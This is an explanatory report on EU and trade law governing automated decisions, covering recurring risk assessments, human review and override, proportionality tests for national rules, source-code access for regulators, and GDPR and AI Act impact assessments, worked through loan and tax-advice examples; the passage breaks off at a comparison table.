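# Recurring risk assessment and human control of automated decisions: what regulators can require without unjustifiably restricting services

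## What are automated decisions, recurring risk assessment and human control?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a firm that software makes, or shapes so strongly that it settles the outcome. For example, a woman might apply on a lender's website for €6,000 to replace her car. The lender's software uses her income, debts and payment history to score how likely she is to repay, compares the score with a cut-off and sends a refusal within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. In France, an applicant in her position has been able since 20 November 2026 to ask for an explanation and for a person to re-examine the refusal, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). This right comes from the European Union's Directive (EU) 2023/2225 (2023) on consumer credit, which each member state has to write into its own law. Some are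 late. In October 2026 the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

Employers, insurers, tax offices and welfare agencies use software in similar ways. The use of algorithms to recruit and manage staff is called algorithmic management. According to EU research cited in ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*, 42% of EU workers were subject to it, and the share was expected to reach 55.5% within five years. Algorithmic management can include software that only records working time, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many workers are subject to automated decisions.

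Regulators have responded with two duties. An organisation that automates decisions may have to reassess the risks at intervals, and it may have to keep a person able to review or overrule the results. Both duties are meant to protect people like the loan applicant. But they take staff time and money, and can slow a service down or make it unprofitable, so a regulator who imposes them has to justify them.

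### The terms, applied to the loan

The lender in the example is the deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system to take or support decisions, whether or not it built the system. A lender that buys its scores from a software company is still the deployer, because it chose to use them on its applicants.

Before switching the system on, the lender may write an impact assessment, which documents how the system is likely to affect people. For a loan score, it would cover which applicants the cut-off excludes, how often the software rejects someone who would have repaid, whether those errors affect some groups more than others, and what a rejected applicant can do about the decision.

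A recurring risk assessment is an assessment of a system's effects that the deployer must repeat on a schedule, after a change, or both. Repeating it matters because its findings can go out of date. For example, interest rates may rise so that households can no longer afford loans they once could, the supplier may update the scoring model, or the lender may start using the score to set credit limits, a purpose nobody examined at the start. A fixed schedule helps with slow shifts that nobody decided on, such as a change in who applies. A duty to reassess after a change covers events between scheduled assessments, such as the arrival of a new model two months after the last one.

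Human control covers arrangements that let a person take, check, overrule or stop automated decisions. One is human review, in which a person re-examines a single automated decision before or after it takes effect. In an override, a person replaces the system's output with a different decision. The French applicant can ask for a review, but an override happens only if the reviewer then grants the loan. A reviewer who reads the whole file and confirms the refusal has still carried out a review.

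This makes override rates hard to interpret. If reviewers at the lender change one refusal in a hundred, the score may be right in nearly every case, or the reviewers may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. To find out which, somebody has to check a sample of the confirmed refusals independently.

### Full automation, decision support and the position of the person

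In full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone acting on the individual case. In decision support, the software supplies a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person decides. For example, a loan officer is using decision support if they read the software's score alongside payslips and a letter from the applicant's employer, and sometimes depart from the score.

The boundary between automated and human decisions depends on what people do in practice. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at the output for three to five seconds and approves it. At that pace, one employee would clear between 720 and 1,200 files an hour. The witness argued that organisations add this step to escape legal rules and human rights principles that would otherwise apply.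 The witness said human involvement is meaningful only when the person has enough time to understand the decision, enough training and enough support, and found the same standard in guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a former group of European data protection authorities. The testimony is one expert's description and doesn't measure how common the practice is. But it explains why the definition of an automated decision has to include outputs that settle the outcome in practice, even if an employee formally approves them.

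The stage at which a person reviews decisions also affects which errors they can see. A loan officer who must approve every refusal can stop a mistaken one before it reaches the applicant. But as applications increase, this review becomes more expensive and the officer is more tempted to approve refusals quickly.

An employee who monitors the system looks at overall figures, such as refusal rates, complaints and defaults among accepted borrowers. They can notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled in a month, which nobody could learn from a single file. They can then move the cut-off or switch the system off. But they will probably never find out about an error in one application, such as an income recorded with a zero missing.

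A reviewer who acts only on request can find the missing zero if the applicant asks for a review. Applicants who do not know that software refused them, or who see no point in complaining, will not ask. A lender can combine these arrangements. If a rule requires "human control" without specifying where in the process a person must act, it is unclear which errors that person is supposed to catch.

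### The proportionality test

A proportionality test is a legal test of whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for it, and imposes no greater burden than the aim justifies. In EU law, the principle appears in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which the European Parliament cited in *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (2026), a resolution on the quality of law-making. Lawyers usually apply the steps in order, and a measure that fails any step fails the test. For example, the test could be applied to a proposed rule that a loan officer must approve every automated refusal before the lender sends it.

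1. **Legitimate aim: what is the measure for, and is that a purpose the law accepts?** Protecting applicants from wrongful refusals is an acceptable purpose. Protecting established banks from online competitors is not.
2. **Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the aim?** It does not have to solve the whole problem, but it has to contribute. If loan officers approve everything in a few seconds, the rule adds a signature and prevents no wrongful refusals.
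3. **Necessity: would something less burdensome work as well?** Review on request might correct the same errors with far fewer staff. The comparison only counts against the rule if the milder alternative protects applicants equally well, so a cheap measure that misses half the errors does not show that the stricter one is unnecessary.
4. **Balance: is the gain worth the cost?** Even the mildest effective measure can cost too much. If compulsory approval led lenders to stop offering small loans, many applicants could end up worse off than they were with an imperfect score.

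Courts do not always separate the steps. The Court of Justice of the European Union often examines suitability and necessity explicitly and treats the balance as part of necessity. Separating them is still useful because suitability and necessity depend largely on evidence about what works, while the balance also requires a judgement about how much burden a given level of protection justifies.

### One test, two objects

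The proportionality test has two uses in this field. It can assess whether a regulator's restriction on a service is justified (the proportionality of the rule) or whether a deployer's use of an automated system is justified, given its effects on people (the proportionality of the automation). The steps are the same, but each use examines a different measure, which a different party must justify and which burdens different people.

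| Step | Applied to the rule: an officer must approve each refusal | Applied to the automation: software refuses loans |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the regulator want to protect applicants? | Does the lender have a lawful purpose, such as avoiding loans that people cannot repay? |
| Suitability | Do officers catch wrongful refusals? | Does the score predict repayment? |
| Necessity | Would review on request catch as many, at less cost? | Would a score based on less personal data, or an officer's decision in borderline cases, work as well? |
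| Balance | Is the protection worth slower or dearer credit? | Are quick decisions and fewer bad loans worth the wrongful refusals that remain? |

Much of the difficulty in debates about automated services comes from confusing whether the automation harms people with whether a rule restricting it is justified. A regulator who proves that loan scores harm applicants has established an aim worth pursuing, but has not shown that the proposed rule would reduce the harm or that a lighter rule would not do the same. A lender who proves that the rule is expensive has not shown that its own scoring is fair to applicants. Both can be in the wrong at once, as when a lender scores applicants poorly and the rule requires a human signature that does nothing to correct the scores. The harm done by the automation does count when someone tests whether the rule is justified, but it is one of several considerations.

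The European Parliament has applied the idea of proportionality both to rules and to automation. In *Strengthening the single market* (2021), a resolution on services, it asked the Commission to help national governments assess the proportionality of new national rules before adopting them. Four months later, in *Digital future of Europe* (2021), it addressed both. It wanted new legislation on AI to avoid unjustified administrative burdens on small firms, and it argued that a clear legal framework was decisive for public support for "the necessity and proportionality of the deployment of such technologies".

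### The European Parliament's resolution of 12 February 2020

The European Parliament's *Automated decision-making processes* (2020) had already covered risk assessment, human control and the free movement of services together. Petra De Sutter tabled the draft, *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020), on behalf of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection six days before the vote. Members adopted it by a show of hands, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020). They deleted a reference to data protection from a recital on the areas of EU law that needed examination, but kept the substance of the paragraphs on risk, human control and services.

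The European Parliament asked the Commission to draw up a scheme for assessing the risks of AI and automated decisions. The stated purpose was to enforce product safety law consistently, so the scheme was not aimed at services such as lending. Parliament addressed risk assessment for services in one sentence, on the importance of properly assessing risks before automating professional services. Its resolution does not require anyone to repeat an assessment. Members did recognise that products may evolve and act in ways nobody foresaw when they first went on sale, which is a reason to reassess them, but they used this point to argue for updated product safety rules.

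The wording on human control is stronger. Wahl's summary for a European law journal, *EP: Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making*, quotes the English text: "humans must always be ultimately responsible for, and able to overrule, decisions" taken in professional services. The resolution gives the medical, legal and accounting professions as examples and adds the banking sector, so it covers the loan applicant's case. Members of the European Parliament also stressed supervision or independent oversight by qualified professionals where legitimate public interests are at stake.

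However, requiring that a person be able to overrule decisions is less demanding than requiring that a person approve each one. A bank could satisfy the wording with an officer who approves refusals, an employee who monitors the system or a reviewer who waits for complaints, as long as that person can change the result. Under a separate paragraph, a consumer who receives a "final and permanent" decision from an automated system should be able to ask for a person to check it and for any mistake to be put right. It is debatable whether a loan refusal is permanent if the applicant can apply again the next month.

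On services, the Parliament listed five existing laws, among them the Services Directive, the Proportionality Test Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and noted that such rules should apply equally to traditional services and those that incorporate automated decisions. The resolution's title mentions the free movement of services, and in a recital the Parliament said it wished to avoid fragmenting the internal market. Yet no paragraph expressly provides that duties to assess risks or keep a person in control must not restrict services unjustifiably, so that limit has to come from the listed laws.

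The resolution refers to the Proportionality Test Directive a second time, in a passage that blurs the assessment of new rules with the assessment of automation. The directive requires governments to examine new rules on regulated professions before adopting them. The resolution uses the words "in line with" to tie the assessment of risks before automating professional services to the directive, although a firm that automates a service is not adopting a rule. Members may have meant that governments should examine the risks when they write rules on automated professional work, or they may have wanted to apply the directive's method to the decision to automate, but the wording does not make clear which. The Polish version in the Official Journal refers to services within regulated professions, which is closer to the directive's subject, but it also places the risk assessment before automation,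 not before regulation. In the official English summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on automated decision-making processes*, the sentence on assessing risks does not mention the directive.

The resolution is not binding; the Parliament sent it to the Council and the Commission so that they could take its views into account, as Wahl explains. Two binding laws, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, followed in 2024, and the European Parliament (2025) cited both in a later resolution. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR already limited decisions based solely on automated processing.

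## When does a rule on automated services restrict them unjustifiably?

An EU member state that makes an automated service harder or more expensive to offer has to justify the rule. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution set no new limit on such rules and relied on existing law. Article 56 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the oldest part of that law, prohibits restrictions on services that a provider in one member state supplies to customers in another. Two directives, one on services in general and one on online services, add more specific conditions. A third directive requires governments to test new rules on professions before adopting them.

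These laws apply to national rules. Duties imposed by the EU itself, such as human oversight under the AI Act, must also be proportionate, but the Court of Justice usually intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. A government that adds its own duty to the EU's faces much closer scrutiny.

### The Treaty freedom to provide services

A rule can restrict services even if it treats domestic and foreign firms alike. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a rule in *Säger v Dennemeyer* (1991). Dennemeyer, a UK company, monitored patents by computer, told their owners when renewal fees were due and paid the fees for them. German law reserved this work for qualified professionals, and a patent agent in Munich sued Dennemeyer.

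According to the case summary *Manfred Sager v Dennemeyer and Co Ltd*, the Court held that such requirements must be objectively necessary to protect the recipients of the service and must go no further than that. A state also cannot rely on an interest that the rules of the provider's home country already protect. The German prohibition failed this test. The judges considered the tasks straightforward and took the high level of computerisation as a sign that the work needed no special professional skill.

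In 1991, computers mostly took over simple tasks, so it was reasonable to infer that an automated service was simple and carried little risk. That inference is much weaker now that software drafts legal and tax advice. A state can fairly argue that a service is difficult and risky even though a machine performs it.

Four years later, in *Gebhard*, the Court gave the test its standard form. A national measure that hinders a Treaty freedom must be justified by a public interest, suitable for its aim and no stricter than necessary, and it must also apply without discrimination. The last condition matters for professional rules because local providers can usually join a national register or obtain a national diploma more easily than foreign ones.

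### The Services Directive

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 sets different conditions for firms that set up in a country and firms that serve it from abroad. If a firm sets up there, the state may impose certain burdensome requirements, such as a minimum number of employees, for any overriding reason in the public interest, including consumer protection. The requirement must not discriminate, and the state may not impose it if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same result.

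Article 16 allows a state to restrict firms that serve the country from abroad for only four reasons: public policy, public security, public health and the protection of the environment. Consumer protection is not one of them, so a state that wants a person to check software to protect customers has a weaker case against a foreign firm than against one on its own territory.

Under Article 9, a state may require authorisation before a service starts only if a milder measure would not achieve the aim, in particular because a later inspection would come too late. For automated services, this depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A state has a better case for requiring prior approval of software that checks structural safety than of software that estimates renovation costs, because a wrong estimate can be corrected after an inspection but a building's collapse cannot be undone.

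The directive excludes banking, credit and insurance, so the online lender in the car-loan example would have to rely on the Treaty. It also excludes healthcare and does not affect labour law, so most rules on algorithmic management fall outside it. Article 16 does not apply to data protection matters or to rules that reserve an activity to a particular profession. In those cases, the Treaty still requires restrictions to be justified unless other EU legislation settles the matter.

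### Online services and their home state

Under the European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), known as the E-Commerce Directive, an online provider answers mainly to the member state where it is established. This applies to what the directive calls the coordinated field, which includes the qualifications a provider needs, how it must behave, and the quality and content of its service. A duty to have a person review automated results would normally fall within this field. Member states also may not require prior authorisation specifically for online services.

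Another state can depart from home-state control only by taking a proportionate measure against a given service that harms, or seriously threatens, public policy, public health, public security or consumers. Before acting, it must ask the home state to deal with the problem and notify both the home state and the European Commission. In urgent cases it can act first and notify them afterwards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these conditions strictly. A 2021 Austrian law required communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for reporting illegal content and to publish regular reports, with fines of up to €10 million. Google, Meta and TikTok objected that their European companies were established in Ireland. The Court explained in *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023) that a state may not impose general and abstract obligations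 on every provider of a category of online services, including those established elsewhere. Otherwise, platforms would face different rules in each country. The same objection would apply to a national law that required every online adviser or marketplace, including foreign ones, to reassess its algorithms once a year.

In June 2026, the Court's Grand Chamber confirmed this approach. Two Czech companies had challenged a French requirement to verify the age of visitors to pornographic websites, and the French company Coyote System had challenged a power to stop driving apps from showing the location of certain police checks. The *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that the Court held the French rules to be within the coordinated field, even though they came partly from criminal law. France therefore could not apply its general age-verification duty directly to the Czech companies,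 but it could send an individual notice to a particular website if it met the other conditions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found in *Information society services* (2026) that the measures appeared proportionate, but that France also had to ask the home state to act and give the required notifications. The French court that referred the case has to check whether France met these conditions. *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* (Sousa, 2026) also stresses that such measures must target identified operators.

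This protects online firms from up to 27 overlapping sets of national duties, but it can leave customers dependent on a foreign authority that has little reason to act quickly. It also makes national duties uneven, because a government can require human review from all its domestic online services while their foreign competitors remain exempt until it acts against them one by one. An EU-wide duty avoids this problem for services that cross borders easily. The directive leaves out some areas, including data protection, taxation and contractual obligations in consumer contracts.

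### Directive 2018/958: testing a rule before adoption

Courts usually examine a restriction after it has taken effect, when firms have already paid to comply or left the market. The European Union's Proportionality Test Directive, *Directive (EU) 2018/958*, requires member states to assess whether a restriction is proportionate before they introduce or amend a rule that limits access to a regulated profession or how its members practise.

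A regulated profession is one that the law opens only to people with particular qualifications. The directive applies to rules on professions covered by the EU's 2005 directive on professional qualifications, including rules that reserve certain activities or titles for members of a profession. The European Commission's *Services Directive Handbook/Proportionality Test Directive Guidance* (2022) lists restrictions on advertising and limits on corporate structures as further examples. The directive does not cover changes that restrict nobody, such as editorial corrections, or requirements that an EU act obliges states to adopt in an exact form.

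The state is responsible for the test, even if a parliament or professional association writes the rule, and must carry it out objectively and independently. This is particularly important for associations, which know the work well but may prefer rules that protect existing members from new competitors. The state also has the burden of proof. It must support its reasons with qualitative evidence and, where possible and relevant, figures, but it doesn't need a particular type of study. A minor change needs a shorter test than a major one.

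Article 7 lists six matters that the state must consider in every case:

- the risks to clients, professionals or third parties
- whether existing rules, such as consumer or product safety law, are insufficient
- whether the new rule is suitable, and whether the state treats similar risks in a similar way
- the effect on free movement, consumer choice and the quality of the service
- whether less restrictive means could achieve the aim
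- the combined effect of the new rule and the restrictions already in force

Where relevant, the state must also consider how complex the tasks are, whether other professions could share them, how supervision within a firm affects the rule's aim, and whether technological change reduces or increases the difference between what professionals and consumers know. Software may reduce that difference by explaining a tax allowance to somebody who could never afford an adviser, or increase it by giving a fluent answer whose errors only an adviser would notice.

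The state must inform the public and involve the people concerned before it adopts the rule. It must also record its reasons in a public database. Afterwards it has to monitor whether the rule remains proportionate in light of later developments, which amounts to a recurring assessment of the regulator's own work. For example, a signature requirement that made sense when software often miscalculated a deduction may be unnecessary five years later, or it may be more useful because of a new type of error.

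However, the directive's test applies only to rules on professions. An accounting firm that replaces half its advisers with software does not have to carry it out, no matter how risky that is for clients. A rule on automated loan refusals would not normally need the test either, since lending is a business, not a regulated profession in this sense.

### What the 2024 review found

In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the European Commission examined how states had applied the directive. Two thirds of states missed the July 2020 deadline for writing it into national law. The Commission also opened proceedings against 23 member states because their national laws did not fully match the directive. It had closed 15 of these cases by September 2024.

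In 20 of the 23 states, the national law did not cover every type of rule it should have. The laws mainly left out rules from parliaments and professional associations. Some governments worried that testing a parliament's proposals would interfere with the separation of powers. Eleven states had shortcomings in the duty to monitor rules after adoption, while others had a clear procedure, such as a report by the national coordinator every two years.

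Of the 24 states that answered a survey, 12 reported specific cases in which the test had helped prevent disproportionate rules, and 17 thought it had improved the quality of assessments. The Commission also compared new assessments with older ones of the same requirements and found improvements in focus, detail and structure in about 63% of cases.

These figures are weak evidence that the directive improves regulation. Governments were reporting on their own performance, and the Commission could not check their answers. Authorities blocked some of the "prevented" rules because a proper assessment was missing, which does not prove that the rules were disproportionate. Longer assessments are also not necessarily better. States often struggled to name their exact aim. The database covered 112 new or amended requirements, and many of the assessments in it lacked supporting data. Several did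 not properly consider less restrictive means or the cumulative effect of existing rules, which are the parts of the test most likely to expose an unnecessary duty.

Some authorities feared that the test would discourage even simple updates to professional rules, and some states wanted an exemption for minor restrictions. The Commission replied that small changes need only a small assessment, and that the Treaty does not allow a general exemption because even minor restrictions must be proportionate. It also mentioned that several states had proposed extending the framework to services outside the regulated professions. That could require more national rules on automated services to be tested before adoption, but it would still not cover firms' own decisions to automate.

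The Commission continued enforcement after the review. Agence Europe reported that the Commission decided to take Bulgaria and Cyprus to the Court of Justice in December 2024 (*EU takes Bulgaria and Cyprus to Court*) and the Czech Republic in July 2025 (*European Commission takes Czech Republic to court*).

### An example: an accountant's signature on automated tax advice

Suppose a member state requires a registered accountant to sign each piece of automated tax advice before the client receives it. A website sells 4,000 pieces of advice a month at €40 each, mostly to employees and small traders who want to know which expenses they can deduct. The national chamber of accountants proposed the rule after several clients received bills for unpaid tax.

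The test applies because the rule reserves an activity to a regulated profession. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the first report on the implementation of the Proportionality Test* (2024) lists accountants among the professions the directive concerns. Because the chamber's members would be paid for signing, the state should not simply adopt the chamber's assessment. It could ask its competition authority for an opinion, which the Commission's review described as good practice.

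Protecting clients from wrong advice is a legitimate aim. So is preventing tax evasion, because mistakes can cost the public money as well as the client. Securing work for accountants is not a legitimate aim. The state needs to know how often the software is wrong, how much the errors cost and whether they can be corrected. A few complaints show that errors occur, but not how often. The state also needs to compare the software's errors with those of human advisers, who make mistakes too.

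**Non-discrimination.** If "registered" means registered in that state alone, the rule favours local firms. The closest precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-Steuerberatungsgesellschaft* (2015), in which a company prepared a German client's tax return from a country that did not regulate tax advice. According to TaxLive's *X-Steuerberatungsgesellschaft*, Germany could not refuse the company access without considering qualifications obtained elsewhere. The Court did accept that ensuring competent advice and preventing tax evasion might justify a qualification rule, but it did not explain how to value a qualification from a country that does not regulate the profession, as PwC noted in *No ban on tax consultancy services from abroad*. The state in the example should at least accept signatures from equivalent foreign professionals.

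Consumer law may already give clients compensation for faulty advice, and the state may already require insurance. If these measures make providers correct their errors, requiring a human signature as well adds little. If clients discover errors only years later, when a provider may have closed, compensation protects them less well than preventing the errors would.

**Suitability.** The signature helps only if accountants find errors. In ten minutes, an accountant can compare a piece of advice with the client's documents, but may miss an error in a complicated calculation. If the state lets unregistered people give the same advice by telephone without a signature, it must also explain why software is riskier.

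**Less restrictive means.** Accountants could instead check a random sample in more depth, re-examine advice when a client asks, or assess the whole system once a year and after every relevant change in tax law. The invented figures below show how these options differ.

| Option | Assumption | Hours a year | Errors it finds best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every piece | 10 minutes each | 8,000 | Visible errors in individual cases, before the client acts | Routine approval without real checking |
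| Sample checks | 300 a month, 30 minutes each | 1,800 | Errors that affect many clients | Most individual errors stay outside the sample |
| Review on request | 3% of clients ask, 30 minutes each | 720 | Errors that the client can notice | Clients often do not know that advice is wrong |
| Periodic assessment | three a year, 100 hours each | 300 | Outdated tax rules and faults in the system's design | Errors between assessments |

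A sample is more likely to catch an error that is common. If *k* of the 4,000 pieces in a month contain the same error, the chance that a sample of 300 misses all of them is roughly (1 − 300/4,000)^*k*, or 0.925^*k*. The sample has about a 4% chance of missing an outdated allowance that affects 40 clients, a 73% chance of missing an error that affects four, and a 92.5% chance of missing a single mistake. These figures assume that accountants recognise every error they see.

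Sampling is good at finding systematic faults but does little to protect a client affected by one unusual mistake. Review on request can correct some of these mistakes, and a periodic assessment can detect an outdated rule before it produces many errors. Together, the three options would take 2,820 hours, about a third of the time required for signatures. But they must also protect clients as well as signatures do. A state may choose a high level of protection, and the fact that a neighbouring country manages without signatures does not prove that the rule is excessive.

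The directive calls for particular care when a state reserves work to professionals only to protect consumers and no one else is at risk. This would make the rule hard to defend as applied to clients who could reasonably choose between a cheap automated answer and a more expensive one signed by an accountant. The state could reply that wrong tax advice also reduces public revenue, but it would then have to show that the loss is substantial and that accountants would prevent it.

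**Wider effects.** Signing would take five full-time accountants, at 1,600 working hours each. At €60 an hour, each signature would add €10 to advice that costs €40. Some clients would probably go without advice, and they might make more mistakes than the software does. Existing restrictions also matter. If only accountants may own a tax advice firm, the new rule would add to an existing obstacle for new competitors.

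On these facts, requiring an accountant's signature on every piece of routine advice would probably be unjustifiable, unless the state had evidence that accountants catch serious errors that the alternatives miss. The state would have a better chance of justifying a narrower rule that required a signature only for choices a taxpayer cannot later reverse, or for advice involving large sums, and used sample checks and review on request for everything else. It would have to monitor the error rate and drop the requirement if signatures stopped making a difference.

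Even a proportionate rule might not apply to every website. A provider established in another member state could invoke home-state control under the E-Commerce Directive. The state imposing the rule might reply that the directive excludes taxation, but a rule on who may give advice mainly regulates a service rather than a tax. If that argument failed, the state would need to take individual action against the provider.

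### The parallel test in world trade law

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since 1995, applies similar ideas to trade in services between WTO members. Its protection is weaker than the EU's, partly because many of its obligations apply only to sectors that a country has agreed to open.

Article VI, on domestic regulation, requires governments to administer general measures in a reasonable, objective and impartial way in the sectors they have opened. It also instructs members to develop rules so that qualification requirements, technical standards and licensing requirements are no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of a service. Members agreed on such rules for accountancy in 1998 but did not make them binding at the time. About 70 members agreed on new rules for domestic regulation in 2021 but left out a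 general necessity test.

In the meantime, Article VI gives foreign firms a narrower protection. It prohibits new requirements that undermine a country's commitments if they are unnecessarily burdensome and others could not reasonably have expected them when the country made those commitments. Few negotiators in the early 1990s were thinking about automated tax advice, but many countries already reserved tax work to professionals. A government could therefore argue that some form of signature requirement was foreseeable.

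If a measure breaches the agreement, the government can try to justify it under Article XIV. This general exception covers measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, health or life, or to enforce laws that are compatible with the agreement, including laws against deceptive practices and laws on personal data. There is no separate exception for consumer protection, so a government defending human review would have to connect it to one of these aims.

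The measure must then pass a second test, set out in the article's opening words. The government must not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with similar conditions, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. The best-known case is *US–Gambling* (2005), in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged American bans on online betting. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals. However, the United States failed the second test because it had not shown that it applied the bans equally to domestic companies that took remote bets on horse races.

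The case also shows who has to prove what. The government first explains why its measure is necessary. The complaining country can then propose a less restrictive alternative. If it does, the government has to show that the alternative would not provide the protection it seeks or is not reasonably available. For the signature rule, the complaining country would probably propose sample checks. Its argument would be stronger if the government required signatures for foreign software but exempted a domestic program.

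### Source-code clauses and access for regulators

Some trade agreements also limit when a government can demand source code, the text that programmers write to make software work. A source-code clause generally prohibits a government from requiring a foreign company to hand over this code as a condition for selling or using its software. Negotiators wanted to prevent governments from forcing companies to reveal trade secrets, which could then reach local competitors.

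The clauses and their exceptions differ:

- The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, protects mass-market software but not software used for critical infrastructure.
- The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, also protects algorithms expressed in source code. It lets regulators and courts demand access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.
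- The EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement allows access under certain orders from courts and competition authorities. It also has an exception for regulators that protect the public safety of users online, and its general exceptions apply as well.

Supporters of these clauses worry about disguised protectionism. A government can say it is checking an algorithm for discrimination while making foreign companies reveal valuable technology or wait months for approval. Because the requirement looks neutral, a foreign company may struggle to prove that the real purpose is to protect domestic firms. Even an inspection made in good faith may deter a small company that fears a leak.

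The opposing argument is that a regulator cannot enforce a duty it has no means of checking. A lender might report that its score does not use an applicant's address, while the program uses a delivery postcode for the same purpose. A regulator that sees only the lender's summary has to trust the company it is supposed to supervise. An exception for specific investigations can give access too late, since a regulator may need access to find the first signs of a problem. In October 2023 the United States, long a supporter of source-code clauses, withdrew its support for one in WTO talks on digital trade, citing the need for room to regulate. The text negotiators presented in July 2024 contained no such clause.

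The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because other evidence is often more useful than source code. Much of the behaviour of a system that learns from data depends on the trained model and the data, so the written code may reveal little about who gets refused. A regulator can learn more by submitting test applications that differ only in postcode, or by examining records of past decisions, and these methods also expose fewer secrets. It is unclear whether every source-code clause covers a trained model, since negotiators drafted many of them with conventional programs in mind.

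The AI Act takes a graduated approach to source code access. Under Article 74, an authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the law. It must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This is close to the necessity step of a proportionality test, since the authority starts with the less intrusive method.

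Recurring risk assessments that require companies to submit test results, error rates and descriptions of changes would rarely conflict with a source-code clause. A duty to deposit the full code with the regulator every year would be much harder to defend. Under the North American agreement, it is doubtful that a routine deposit would count as a specific inspection or examination. A regulator that wanted the code would have a stronger case if it first identified a problem in the periodic assessment and then requested the parts of the program it needed to investigate.

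## What should be shown before a service is automated?

The Proportionality Test Directive does not cover a firm's own decision to automate, but two other EU laws come closer to requiring firms to justify it. The GDPR requires many deployers to write an impact assessment before they process personal data, and the AI Act will require a second one from some deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers carry out both assessments themselves, so their value depends largely on which questions deployers have to answer and who checks the answers.

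### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the assessment. For automated decisions, the controller is normally the deployer. The article's examples of high-risk processing include a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which fits the online lender almost exactly. The duty can also apply to a lender whose loan officers rely on the software's scores, because the software does not have to decide alone.

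Paragraph 7 sets the minimum contents. The controller must:

- describe the processing and its purposes
- assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes
- assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- set out the measures it plans to take against those risks

Point (b) of the paragraph is the closest thing in EU law to a general duty to justify automation, but it concerns the processing of personal data. A lender can explain why it needs an applicant's income and payment history without comparing its software with a loan officer, who would need much the same information.

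The controller also writes the purpose that it then uses to judge necessity. If the lender's purpose is "to answer every application within ten seconds", only full automation can meet it. If the purpose is to avoid loans that people cannot repay, the lender has to consider whether an officer could decide the borderline cases. A fair assessment would therefore state the purpose without mentioning automation. It would then compare the planned system with at least the current process, a version that uses less data, and a version in which software only supports a person's decision. Article 35 does not explicitly require any of these comparisons.

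Comparing automated decisions with staff decisions requires error rates for the people the system will affect. A supplier's good results for salaried borrowers in another country are weak evidence about self-employed applicants in this one. The lender also needs to know how often its own staff make mistakes, because software that wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants may still be an improvement.

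The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. It must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", and it can withhold information to protect commercial or public interests. Failing to carry out a required assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to IAPP's *WP29 proposes DPIA guidelines shedding light on high risk processing* (2017). The controller must review the processing later if the risk changes, but it carries out the first assessment before anybody has seen the system handle real cases.

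Under Article 36, the controller must consult the data protection authority if the assessment indicates a high risk that its planned measures would not sufficiently reduce. The authority then has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law. It can also use its other powers, including a ban. The authority can therefore refuse permission, but usually only if the controller's own assessment leads it to ask, so a lender that concludes its safeguards are adequate can start without consulting the authority.

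A member state's law can be stricter for tasks carried out in the public interest, including social protection and public health, and require the controller to obtain the authority's permission first.

### What the AI Act adds

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The online lender must therefore carry out the assessment if its score is a high-risk AI system. A private employer that uses software to rank job applicants normally does not have to, although the AI Act also treats such systems as high-risk. That employer may still need an assessment under the GDPR.

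Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often it will be used, and which groups it is likely to affect. The deployer must also identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, describe how people will oversee the system, and explain what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This takes the assessment well beyond data protection. But none of the six elements concerns necessity or alternatives, so a welfare agency could complete all of them without explaining why it needs the software.

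Deployers that have already completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) add the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to it. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the two, puts necessity and proportionality in the data protection part, next to data minimisation and accuracy. This placement is a sensible reading of the laws behind the two assessments, but a deployer that follows the template may never consider whether a different kind of automation, or no automation, would do less harm.

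| | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
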